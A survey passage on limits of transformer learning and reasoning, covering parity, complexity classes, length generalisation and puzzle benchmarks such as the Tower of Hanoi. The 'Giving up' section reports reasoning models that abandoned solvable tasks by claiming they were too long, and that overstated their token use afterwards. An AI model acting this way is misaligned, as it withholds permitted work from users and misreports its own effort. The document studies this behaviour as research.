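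The conjecture is that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task if and only if the globality stays constant as inputs grow. Abbe and colleagues prove only part of the "only if" direction, for a variant with one ring or three and an idealised, limited-precision form of gradient descent. The "if" direction is hard to reconcile with parity over all the bits. The number of 1s determines the parity, so the globality is at most 1, and the conjecture read literally implies that the task is learnable. Sensitivity and globality seem to measure different kinds of difficulty. Both analyses concern networks that start from random weights, whereas a pretrained model already has much useful structure.

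### What worked steps change

Both difficulties disappear for parity if the training examples show the intermediate steps, which are the parity of the first relevant bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each step depends on only the previous one and one more bit, so the globality falls to 2 and the sensitivity of each step stays constant however long the string is. For the hidden subset of 100 bits, the learner can find one new position at a time from at most 100 candidates, instead of finding the whole subset at once from 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that transformers can learn hidden parities efficiently in this way.

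The model still needs a source for these steps. Abbe and colleagues prove that giving a model room to write intermediate steps, without showing it what to write, does not help with their ring task. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* describes a method in which the model forms its own internal steps, but it trains in phases on the parity of the first bit, then the first two, and so on. Training therefore still supplies the intermediate answers, as the answers to easier problems.

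A model that has learned to write out intermediate steps can later learn to answer without them. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a simplified one-layer transformer first learns to write out the running totals. It then trains on chains with more and more of the early steps missing, until it gives the parity directly. Its activation function already equals 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd numbers, so it only has to learn which bits to count. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a transformer with log₂ k layers, using slightly more than n² examples at each stage. In the same setting, without intermediate answers, no method that uses a polynomial number of examples and gradient queries beats chance.

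*Ceiling of a Task* reports less idealised experiments in which 15 of 18 small transformers learned to give the parity without writing anything first, when training supplied the correct running total at each position. This kind of network can therefore do the task in one pass, so its failure without that help was a limit of training, not computation.

### Chains longer than any in training

The steps might still work only for problems about as long as those in training. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, using an idealised learner introduced by Xinting Huang and colleagues. For each length n, the learner receives every correct chain of thought, and every beginning of one, up to n tokens including the input. It then picks a transformer that predicts every next token correctly, preferring simple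 ones. It chooses from a restricted class, in which one position's influence on another depends only on the distance between them and vanishes beyond some distance. A task generalises in length if, once n is large enough, the chosen transformer also predicts every token correctly up to a longer test length f(n).

Huang and colleagues showed that this learner generalises to longer inputs on tasks that C-RASP programs can solve. Kraus and colleagues proved that, with a finite set of symbols and standard ways of encoding position, any yes/no task that such a program can solve with a chain of thought lies in TC0, a class that already contains everything a transformer can do in one pass. A chain of thought therefore doesn't expand the class of tasks on which this learner is guaranteed to generalise to longer inputs.

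Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, attributes the result to how little the program can read back from its own chain. It can only count symbols and look at tokens a fixed distance away. In a chain of a million tokens, a count takes about 20 bits, whatever the chain contains, and a fixed-depth circuit can handle a number of that size directly.

The format of the chain of thought matters even for tasks inside TC0. To write running totals for parity, a model must keep finding its place in the input, which C-RASP can't do in general. Kraus and colleagues found a format that needs only counting. The model alternates between "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For 1101 it writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer.

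They also found a way to remove the limit by changing the input and the chain. Each input token gets a unique marker, or signpost, so the chain can refer to a place by name. The chain also records changes of value instead of values. Suppose the log for one place contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. The model can work out by counting that the place started at 0 and now holds 1, without having to find the latest entry. With both changes, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at any length, using a chain only a constant factor longer than the computation and its input.

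The proof needs an unlimited supply of signposts, but a real model has a fixed input window, and Kraus and colleagues point out that a window of N tokens needs only N/2 of them. They trained transformers with 25 million weights on lengths up to 30 and tested them up to 60. With the counting format, the models could still compute parity at twice the training length, while with the ordinary format they failed. With signposts alone, they could track five shuffled objects at up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding logs of changes improved this further. These figures come from the three best runs, which the team selected using a validation set that included longer inputs, so they show what the formats make possible more than what a typical run would achieve. Using ordinary numbers as signposts in prompts also generally helped three pretrained models, including Llama 3.3 70B, particularly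 on longer problems.

### From "fails at some length" to "cannot learn"

Wei uses the theorem to argue that transformers cannot learn structural generalisation, the ability to interpret familiar constructions in new and more deeply nested combinations. Wei defines it as correctly evaluating every expression that a finite set of rules can generate, at any depth. English can express nested true/false formulas in words, as in "either both true and it is not the case that false or false". If TC0 and NC1 differ, as most theorists suspect, evaluating such formulas lies outside TC0, and Wei concludes that a pure transformer cannot learn to do this, with or without a chain of thought.

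The theorem supports only a weaker conclusion. For a task outside TC0, Kraus and colleagues show that *some* test-length function f exists for which generalisation from n to f(n) fails for infinitely many n. That function may grow extremely fast, so the result is compatible with a learner that always succeeds at a thousand times its training length. The theorem also covers only one idealised learner. Real training has worse data and optimisation, but it might also settle on a different solution.

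Wei accepts that a function in TC0 can pass any finite test, and calls such a function a "mirage" of the true rule. But by that standard people don't have the true rule either, since, as Wei notes, they struggle with three levels of centre embedding, as in "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died". He replies that linguists care about competence, not the limits of performance. That is a reasonable way to study grammar but a poor basis for predicting what a machine will fail to do.

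The theorem also can't explain the test scores that motivate the argument. On the SLOG benchmark, transformers scored 40.6% on the relevant categories, and systems with built-in knowledge of sentence structure scored 70.8%. But the tests go from 3 to 12 levels deep, and a fixed-depth circuit can evaluate formulas that deep. Wei's claim that the comparison is uneven is better supported, because the higher-scoring systems started with the rules for combining meanings and didn't have to learn them.

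### Bounds nobody can compute

Even when a task does generalise in length, no algorithm can determine in general how long the training examples have to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves this even for C-RASP programs that nest counting only two levels deep.

Two programs can agree on every short string and differ only on some very long one, so a learner needs examples at least that long to be sure of telling them apart. If an algorithm could compute a sufficient length from the size of the programs, it could also decide whether two programs are equivalent by trying every string up to that length. But a C-RASP program can encode an equation in whole numbers, with the number of x's in a string standing for the value of x, so that it accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970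 that no algorithm can decide whether such equations have solutions, a problem known as Hilbert's tenth.

For any given size of program, some finite string length is always enough, but as programs get larger, this length grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Real hardware stores numbers with a fixed precision. For transformers with that restriction, the same paper gives a bound that is computable but exponential in the size of the program. In the worst case, the learner needs a string that long.

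*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a refinement of this bound to explain why transformers fail to learn parity in experiments, even for strings with at most k = 50 ones. C-RASP can express parity for strings with at most k ones, so the theory predicts that training will eventually succeed. But the length of the shortest known program for this task grows as a power of k, which gives a bound on the number of examples that is exponential in k. Checking whether a string has more than k ones needs a program whose length grows only with log k, so a number of examples polynomial in k is enough. These are upper bounds, so they are consistent with the failure at k = 50 but don't prove that it had to happen.

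### Very wide networks

*Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) defines what it means for a model to "capture" a task. The model trains on problems up to some size, then gets a fixed number of additional examples each time the size doubles. It has captured the task if this keeps its accuracy at a chosen level for every larger size T.

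An infinitely wide transformer provably cannot capture a task if every method that solves most instances needs substantially more than T³ steps, where T is the input length in tokens. If very wide finite networks behave like infinite ones, the limit falls to about T². A network of fixed width would be expected to have such a limit, because one pass takes about T² operations. The new result is that a limit remains even with unlimited width. This argument is sounder than the similar one in *Hallucination Stations* because it applies only to a single pass, not to chains of thought.

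In their experiments, transformers captured sorting, matching a short string and continuing a repeated pattern, but not finding shortest paths, finding the maximum flow through a network or parsing with a grammar. The bound predicts the failure on parsing if parsing needs more than T² steps, which nobody has proved. It does not rule out shortest paths or maximum flow, so those failures must have another cause.

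### Rules that no efficient learner can find

Cryptography provides the strongest case for a ceiling on learning from examples. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to construct pseudorandom functions. Anyone who knows such a function's secret key, perhaps 128 bits long, can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient procedure can distinguish the outputs from coin tosses, even if it chooses the inputs. An efficient learner that predicted new outputs noticeably better than chance could be used to distinguish them from coin tosses, so no such learner can exist.

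The data contain enough information to identify the key. Each yes/no output rules out about half the remaining keys, so somewhat more than 128 outputs normally leave only the right one. But trying all the keys at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years.

Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that quite simple rules can be this hard to learn. If an efficient learner could do even slightly better than chance on every nested true/false formula, or on every circuit in TC0, it could be used to break RSA encryption. TC0 circuits are particularly relevant because they need no more sequential depth than one pass of a transformer. The difficulty lies in finding the rule, and it applies to any efficient learner, including people and language models.

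Worked steps could remove the obstacle here too, since the intermediate values of a cipher would generally reveal its key. But they don't always help. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) proves that when worked steps come from a mixture of thinkers with different methods, in some cases an efficient learner could break a form of encryption based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

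All of this assumes that secure cryptography exists, which nobody has proved. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not disprove that assumption, because a pseudorandom function only has to resist attacks that run in polynomial time, and the new algorithms for 3-SAT take far longer. The general result also does not depend on any particular cipher, because any function that is easy to compute and hard to invert can be used to build a pseudorandom one. Proofs that assume exponential security deserve more caution now. One example is the lattice result in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, which assumes that no attack runs in 2^o(n) time. The refuted hypothesis was the same kind of claim about 3-SAT.

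It is much less clear that tasks outside cryptography are like this. Cipher designers remove every partial clue, so that someone who has most of the key right still predicts no better than chance. In medicine, a doctor who knows half the relevant signs of a disease usually does better than one who knows none, and gradient training can use this partial success.

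## Small models trained from scratch on known tasks

Proofs about training mostly concern idealised learners or very long inputs, so researchers also train real networks on tasks they define themselves. They choose the rule, generate the examples and start from random weights, so the network can't have picked up answers from the internet. They can also rule out a data limit by checking that the examples contain enough information to determine the rule. When the network fails, changing one part of the training at a time can show why. For example, if the same network succeeds when given hints during training, a training limit caused the original failure.

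### Learning the parts and learning the whole

The best-known early study of step-by-step tasks, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), lacked this control. It tested OpenAI's models on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The team then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on the problem sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the examples showed every step of the working. Another run of 420,000 training steps, which cost $50,000, didn't help with larger problems.

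Dziri and colleagues blamed errors that accumulate over many steps, and also concluded that the models were matching fragments of computations from their training data. The partial computations needed for a problem had usually appeared more often in that data when GPT-3 solved it than when it failed. But GPT-3 had also trained on a huge amount of text that the team couldn't inspect. Of its correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, 82.3% followed written working with at least one mistake, so the model may have remembered those products from pretraining.

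Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) removed that uncertainty in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* by training models from scratch, using the LLaMA design with 150 million weights. In one of their four tasks, the last two characters of a word are the first two of the next word in a chain. The model has to follow the chain and write down the neighbour of each word it reaches, while ignoring false matches. They also trained the model on the parts of this task, such as copying words and following a chain.

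The model learned all the parts perfectly, but it needed about a million examples to learn the whole task, roughly ten times as many as it needed for all the parts together. Practice on the parts made little difference. On the other three tasks, learning the composition also took more data than relearning every part would have.

The model did learn the task, so this is inefficient learning rather than a ceiling. A simple search program that had the parts ready-made worked out how to combine them from a single example, so the examples weren't the problem either. A smaller network with 28 million weights learned the task from 300,000 examples when training also rewarded it for getting intermediate results right. Without that help, the larger network scored 0% after training on the same number of examples. Thomm and colleagues later gave the task to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model,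 which got 70% right when the prompt explained the procedure and asked for step-by-step working.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, show even more clearly that intermediate results can matter more than size. They trained a two-layer network on 80,800 four-digit by four-digit multiplications. It got less than 1% of the answers right, and a twelve-layer network did no better. Both soon learned the lowest two digits of the answer and the highest, but never the four in the middle, which depend on many pairs of input digits.

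The same two-layer network reached 100% when training began with written working and removed a little more of it at each stage. It also reached 99% without written working when it was trained to predict a running total for each digit. For 12 × 34, those totals are 8 for the units, 4 + 6 = 10 for the tens, and 3 plus the carried 1 for the hundreds, which gives 408. Two layers are therefore enough, and the original failure came from how the network was trained. The small training set may also have contributed, because 80,800 examples are only about 0.1% of all such multiplications. Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with two billion weights that reached 95%.

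### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Altabaa and colleagues ran a much broader experiment, published in October 2026. They took seven theories of what a transformer can do without writing out its steps, and worked out whether each theory implies that a given task is easy or hard:

- **Star-free.** Each attention head reads exactly one earlier position. Such a network can follow the order of events but can't keep track of whether a count is odd or even.
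- **AC0.** Each head again reads one position, which may also come later in the text. A task is easy if fixed-depth circuits without vote-counting gates can do it.
- **TC0.** Attention can average over many positions, so the circuits may also use gates that count votes.
- **C-RASP.** Programs in this counting language can't look up an item by its content.
- **MPC**, or massively parallel computation. Each position is like a computer that exchanges limited messages with the others for a fixed number of rounds, with unlimited computation in between.
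- **BAPO**, or bounded attention prefix oracle. A task is easy if, wherever one cuts the input in two, a short summary of the first part and a few tokens from it are enough to get the answer from the second.
- **Sensitivity.** A task is hard if Hahn and Rofin's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length. This is the only one of the seven that concerns learning, and it applies to only nine of the tasks.

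Some of the 19 tasks are simple questions about a string of bits: whether all or any of them are 1, which value is more common, and whether the number of 1s is odd. Others require the model to fetch items from given positions, or to combine bits from a few positions that it has to discover. The rest are binary addition, tracking nested brackets, chains of one to three lookups, and questions about which points in a network of links are connected.

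For the main test, all the networks had 4 layers, 4 attention heads and a width of 256 numbers per token. The team trained each one on inputs of a single size between 8 and 256, using 256 to 65,536 examples, and repeated every combination with five random seeds. They rescaled accuracy so that the best constant guess scores 0% on most tasks. They counted a size as solved if any run reached 90% on this scale, which means 95% of answers correct on a balanced yes/no task. A task counted as easy if a network solved it at size 256.

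A separate test measured length generalisation. The team trained networks on sizes 8 to 32 and required them to succeed at every tested size up to 256. Success often depends on the positional encoding, which represents each token's position, so the team tried nine encodings with three network sizes. They trained each of the 27 configurations with five seeds, and one success among the 135 networks was enough. Both tests therefore show what training can find at least once, which may be much better than the result of a typical run.

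### What the networks learned

The networks learned majority at every size, and some that had trained only on short strings still computed it correctly at length 256. This contradicts the three theories in which attention can't average over the whole input.

The networks failed to learn parity at every size. After training on 65,536 examples of 8-bit strings, the five networks got only 49.7% to 59.1% of a sample of their own training examples right. Only 256 such strings exist, so each network had trained on every string about 2,000 times and still hadn't memorised the answers. The training recipe must be part of the explanation, since Hahn and Rofin's networks sometimes learned parity on 25-bit strings.

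Parity over a few hidden positions was barely learnable. At each size from 64 upwards, at most one of the 25 runs succeeded. This fits the earlier argument about hidden subsets, since 256 positions contain 32,640 possible pairs.

In the lookup tasks, one hop means finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and moving to the next symbol after it. In the string b d a b c a, the last symbol is a, and one hop goes to the earlier a and then to the b that follows it. A second hop goes from that b to the earlier b, and then to d. The networks learned one hop, and 5 of the 27 configurations extended it to length 256. They learned two hops only at size 8, and never learned three.

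"Never" here means within 65,536 examples and 2,048 training steps, which may not be enough. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models on questions like "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", which takes two steps, or hops. The models had to answer without writing out the intermediate names. They needed about 20,000 training questions for two hops, 200,000 for three, and two million for four. On four hops, a model scored only 6.3% with about one million questions and 100% with about two million. An experiment that stopped at one million would have looked like strong evidence of a ceiling.

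Training the models on two hops first, then three, then four greatly reduced the data they needed, to five times the original number of four-hop questions. Yao and colleagues used fixed facts that a model could store in its weights, while the links in the other experiment changed with every input. Even so, their result makes it hard to treat the failure on three hops as permanent. It also suggests that the data needed grows quickly with the number of hops, though three chain lengths are weak evidence for an exponential trend.

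Checking whether a link appears in a list was surprisingly difficult. Networks trained only on the final answer failed. When the training data also marked whether each link in the list was the right one, the networks solved every size except 128, where the best run narrowly missed the threshold. Altabaa and colleagues are probably right to take this as evidence of a training limit. But they also moved the question from the end of the input to the beginning, so that the network could compare each link with it immediately. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the extra answers from that of the new order.

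The bracket tasks show that whether a task appears learnable can depend heavily on the set-up. With one type of bracket and no limit on nesting, the main networks succeeded only up to size 64, even when they trained on longer strings. In the length test, one network with half the width and no positional encoding trained only on sizes up to 32, yet it succeeded at every tested size up to 256.

### Why predictions of failure did better

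The table gives the number of tasks on which each theory agreed with the results. The last row is a baseline that labels every task "hard".

| Theory | Same size as in training (19 tasks) | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 15 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| C-RASP | 16 | 13 | 12 |
| MPC | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| BAPO | 12 | 8 | 8 |
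| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 | 10 | 15 |

C-RASP did best in the two tests of small networks. Two of its three mistakes in the main test were on fetching an item and following one hop. Both tasks need lookup by content, which C-RASP leaves out. Under TC0 and MPC, 17 of the 19 tasks count as easy, and both scored lower than answering "hard" for every task would have.

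In the main test, the seven theories together predicted "hard" 40 times and were right 34 times, and predicted "easy" 83 times and were right only 47 times. Part of the gap arises because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard. A good explanation for the rest is that predictions of "easy" are usually based on hand-built weights that training may never find, and membership in TC0 doesn't even guarantee that such weights exist.

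A prediction that a task is hard can also be right for the wrong reason. All six theories that apply to finding a path between two points predict that it is hard, because the task outgrows a fixed set of resources as the network of links gets larger. But the trained models failed even with eight points, where the shortest path has at most seven links. A limit that appears only as the problem grows is unlikely to have caused that failure, though the scores still credit all six theories with a correct prediction.

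### From small models to large ones

Altabaa and colleagues gave five pretrained models, including GPT-5 from August 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2, an explanation of each task and three solved examples. With reasoning switched off, the models succeeded robustly only at checking whether every bit is 1 and whether a link is in a list. The small networks had failed to learn the link task from final answers alone. But the pretrained models failed on majority and on fetching an item from a long list, both of which the small networks had learned.

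With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most settings and failed only on the bracket tasks, binary addition and one task that combined three fetched bits. The bracket failures are probably due to the answer format. At size 128, the model had to list, at each of 257 points, every symbol that could legally come next, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. In binary addition, 3% to 25% of answers ran out of space, depending on the input format, but excluding them would not have changed the verdict.

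A small network's failure is therefore poor evidence that a large model will fail, especially if the large model can write out its steps. A small network's success also doesn't guarantee that a large model will succeed. But the comparison is uneven, because a small network could get 65,536 training examples for one task, while a pretrained model got three in its prompt. The large models may have failed some tasks because the tests didn't elicit abilities they had.

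Training the large models further gives a fairer test. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The models were better at finding the symbol to the right of a given one than the symbol to its left, although a theory based on C-RASP implies that the two tasks are equally hard. Targeted training removed this difference on tasks where the theory guarantees length generalisation, but the limits on length remained on tasks without that guarantee.

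In theory, a transformer's ability to copy strings with repeated characters should not extend to arbitrary lengths, but pretraining can hide this limit on short inputs. The larger models copied strings of up to 50 characters almost perfectly, even when characters were repeated. On paragraphs of about 500 tokens of meaningless Latin, Veitsman and colleagues found that copying errors began mainly at words that were followed by different words in different parts of the text, which is where the theory suggests a transformer should lose track of its position. The theory predicted where errors would occur better than it predicted the input length at which they would become common.

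Small experiments can also predict which of two designs will work better at a larger scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) took conclusions from artificial tasks and networks with fewer than 100 million weights, and tested them in 64 new training runs with models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights and one to two trillion tokens of text. Most of the conclusions held up. For example, adding Canon layers, which mix information between neighbouring tokens, consistently improved transformers at both scales. In the large runs, some alternatives to standard attention matched or beat transformers on average benchmark scores but couldn't reliably retrieve information from a 500-token text.

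## Puzzles whose difficulty can be turned up

Results from small networks don't reliably carry over to large ones, so other researchers test finished models directly by giving them the same puzzle at increasing sizes. The rules and wording stay the same, so in principle only the complexity changes, and a program checks every move.

The most popular of these puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution is to move the n − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg, move the largest to the third, and then move the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves,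 eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known study of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used puzzles because they suspected that problems from mathematics tests had leaked into the models' training data. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better in 2025.

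They used three puzzles besides the Tower of Hanoi. In checker jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding into a gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In river crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In blocks world, the model rearranges stacks of blocks.

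The team compared models that write a long chain of thought with closely related models that don't. The main pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer.

On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both kinds dropped to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

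The reasoning models wrote more as puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most were far below their token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that current approaches may be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

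Gary Marcus, who had welcomed the study as support for his own view, still thinks the industry has not faced up to it. In a February 2026 post, *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, he mocks Silicon Valley for dismissing its critics and cites a new review from Caltech and Stanford that catalogues many kinds of reasoning failure. (He discloses that one of the review's authors, Noah Goodman, worked at his first startup.) Marcus concludes that companies should look for alternatives to language models. A catalogue can show that failures are widespread, but each was found in particular models at a particular time, so it can't show that later models will fail in the same way.

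### What the critics got right

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the quickest reply, objected to several of the findings separately. Alex Lawsen wrote the comment with Claude Opus, which did most of the writing.

Lawsen argued that models collapse on the Tower of Hanoi because they reach their token limit. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which is over the limit of 64,000. Models were therefore bound to score zero on the largest towers in the original study. But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the full solution takes about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this gap and suggested that models stop early even when they have tokens left. In one replication, a model stopped "to avoid making this too long".

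Shojaee and colleagues answered this in a November 2025 revision. They dropped towers of more than 12 disks and reported where the first wrong move occurs. With eight disks it comes at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks usually within the first 100 of 1,023. Abbreviating the answer would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not an illegal move at step 40.

The objection to river crossing was correct. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so the original study had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. The revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The collapse still appears in the remaining puzzles, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

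Lawsen also pointed out that the blocks world prompt asks for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, although the checker also accepted longer ones. The replies in the revised paper don't address this.

The third dispute is about code. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for solid statistics. Writing out the 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. The Apple team replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so producing one doesn't show understanding. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. That is a fair defence of the experiment, but it narrows the conclusion, because a model that can state the rule correctly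 but makes a mistake somewhere in 255 applications of it has a different problem from one that never learned the rule.

Critics had also suggested that supplying the algorithm made no difference because models already know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi. The revision therefore repeats the test on checker jumping, a less familiar puzzle, where supplying the algorithm did not improve results either.

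A model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so a long answer has many opportunities for an unlucky pick. The team also ran DeepSeek-R1 with this randomness switched off, and it still collapsed on every puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi it did slightly worse, failing at eight disks, where the usual setting had solved 18.2%. In blocks world, the random picks delayed the collapse from 4 blocks to 30. The experiment rules out unlucky picks as the main cause, but not small errors in the calculated probabilities, which remain when the randomness is gone.

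### Giving up

The Apple team thought the drop in reasoning effort suggested a limit on how far extra thinking can scale. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a follow-up study with Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead interprets it as a sign that the model gives up on puzzles it is likely to fail.

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often this happens. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi problems with up to 12 disks, all of which fitted within the models' token limits. They then used a panel of language models to identify answers that claimed the task was too long to complete, a behaviour they call context anxiety. It accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek-R1's. These were the two reasoning models the Apple study had relied on most, and both gave up nearly every time on the hardest problems.

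When the MIT team asked models afterwards how many tokens an answer had taken, those that had given up overestimated by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%.

So the shrinking effort is at least partly specific to certain models. Only 11% of failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model, involved giving up, as did 5% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. But both models still failed on large towers, usually by attempting the puzzle and getting it wrong, so shrinking effort can't fully explain the collapse.

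### How small errors produce a sudden fall

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute the wrong answers to small errors in attention rather than a failure of reasoning. At each step of a long procedure, a model needs only a few of the earlier tokens, such as two digits and a carry. Attention should ignore the rest, but a trained model's weights are slightly off, so each irrelevant token has a small influence. Longer texts contain more of these tokens, so their combined influence is greater.

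The effect is an error in the list of numbers the model uses to choose its next token. While the error is small, the correct token is still the closest match, so the model writes it and the error disappears. Once the error passes a threshold, a wrong token becomes the closest match, and the model writes that instead.

To turn this into a formula, they look at the largest error that occurs while the model writes an answer. They assume that it can point in q independent directions, roughly the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly win, and that in each direction it follows a bell curve whose width grows in proportion to the task's size c. The accuracy a is then the probability that the error stays below the threshold:

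a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. The function γ(s, y) is the integral of tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to y, and Γ(s) is the same integral taken to infinity. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table shows the results for r = 0.0001 alongside those of a simpler theory, in which every step has the same independent chance of an error. That chance is set to about 0.46% so that the two agree at 100 steps.

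| Size of task (c) | Accumulating error, q = 2 | Constant error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | nearly 100% | 96% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

When errors accumulate, accuracy stays almost perfect for a while and then drops quickly. The drop looks even steeper when plotted against the number of disks, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If c is the number of moves, the same formula gives 92% for six disks, 46% for seven, 14% for eight, 4% for nine and 1% for ten. These values are illustrative and aren't fitted to Apple's data, but anyone who saw them on a chart would probably conclude that reasoning had collapsed at seven or eight disks. The model doesn't change at that point; the same noise accumulates over more moves.

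Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The eight tasks were:

- reversing a list
- applying a chain of simple calculations to a number
- the number-choosing task from *Faith and Fate*
- the Tower of Hanoi
- ordinary addition
- addition by a prescribed method
- binary addition
- multiplying 7,869 by numbers of growing length.

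Their version of the Tower of Hanoi is particularly useful because it varies the length of the answer without changing the puzzle. There are always ten disks, and the model has to give only the first c moves. The disks' labels are shuffled, which makes a memorised solution useless, and the prompt includes exact instructions for working out which disk to move. Accuracy still fell as c grew, and the formula fitted the decline. This agrees with Apple's finding that supplying the algorithm doesn't help, and the two teams disagree mostly about what to call the decline.

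The formula also fitted most of the other results, but it failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different methods for different lengths. When they made the model follow a single method, the formula fitted again, which supports their suspicion.

A good fit supports the shape of the curve more strongly than it supports the mechanism. The formula has two adjustable numbers per model and task, and Raju and Netrapalli report that a version in which errors build up more slowly fits about as well. They preferred their formula because its values of q are easier to interpret.

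A better test of the mechanism is to use it to reduce errors. If attention strays to the wrong digits, labelling each digit should help. The researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that 7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, which labels each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Flash's weights had not changed, so the problem size at which it had previously failed was not a ceiling even for that model.

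### Does the error rate stay constant or grow?

Raju and Netrapalli say that a constant error rate per token fits their data poorly, but Laber, Shafi and colleagues found that a very similar assumption fits well in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026). They tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The tasks were adding up to 500 small numbers, checking nested brackets, computing parity and finding the item at a given position in a list.

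In the statistical model, a language model's accuracy decays as exp(−n/ν) towards a minimum, such as 50% for guessing on a yes/no task. Here n is the number of items, and a larger ν means slower decay. For addition, ν was about 26 in the smallest language model and 364 in the largest, which correspond to error rates of about 4% and 0.3% per number.

The scale grew roughly as the number of weights to the power 0.69, so doubling the size of the model multiplied it by about 1.6. On that trend, handling lists ten times as long would take a model about 28 times as large. Larger models didn't solve the problems in fewer tokens. Laber and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that scaling up alone is a good strategy. The returns do diminish, but the curve has no maximum, so it doesn't show a ceiling. It also comes from one family of small distilled models, built on two different base designs,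 and the team says it may not hold for others.

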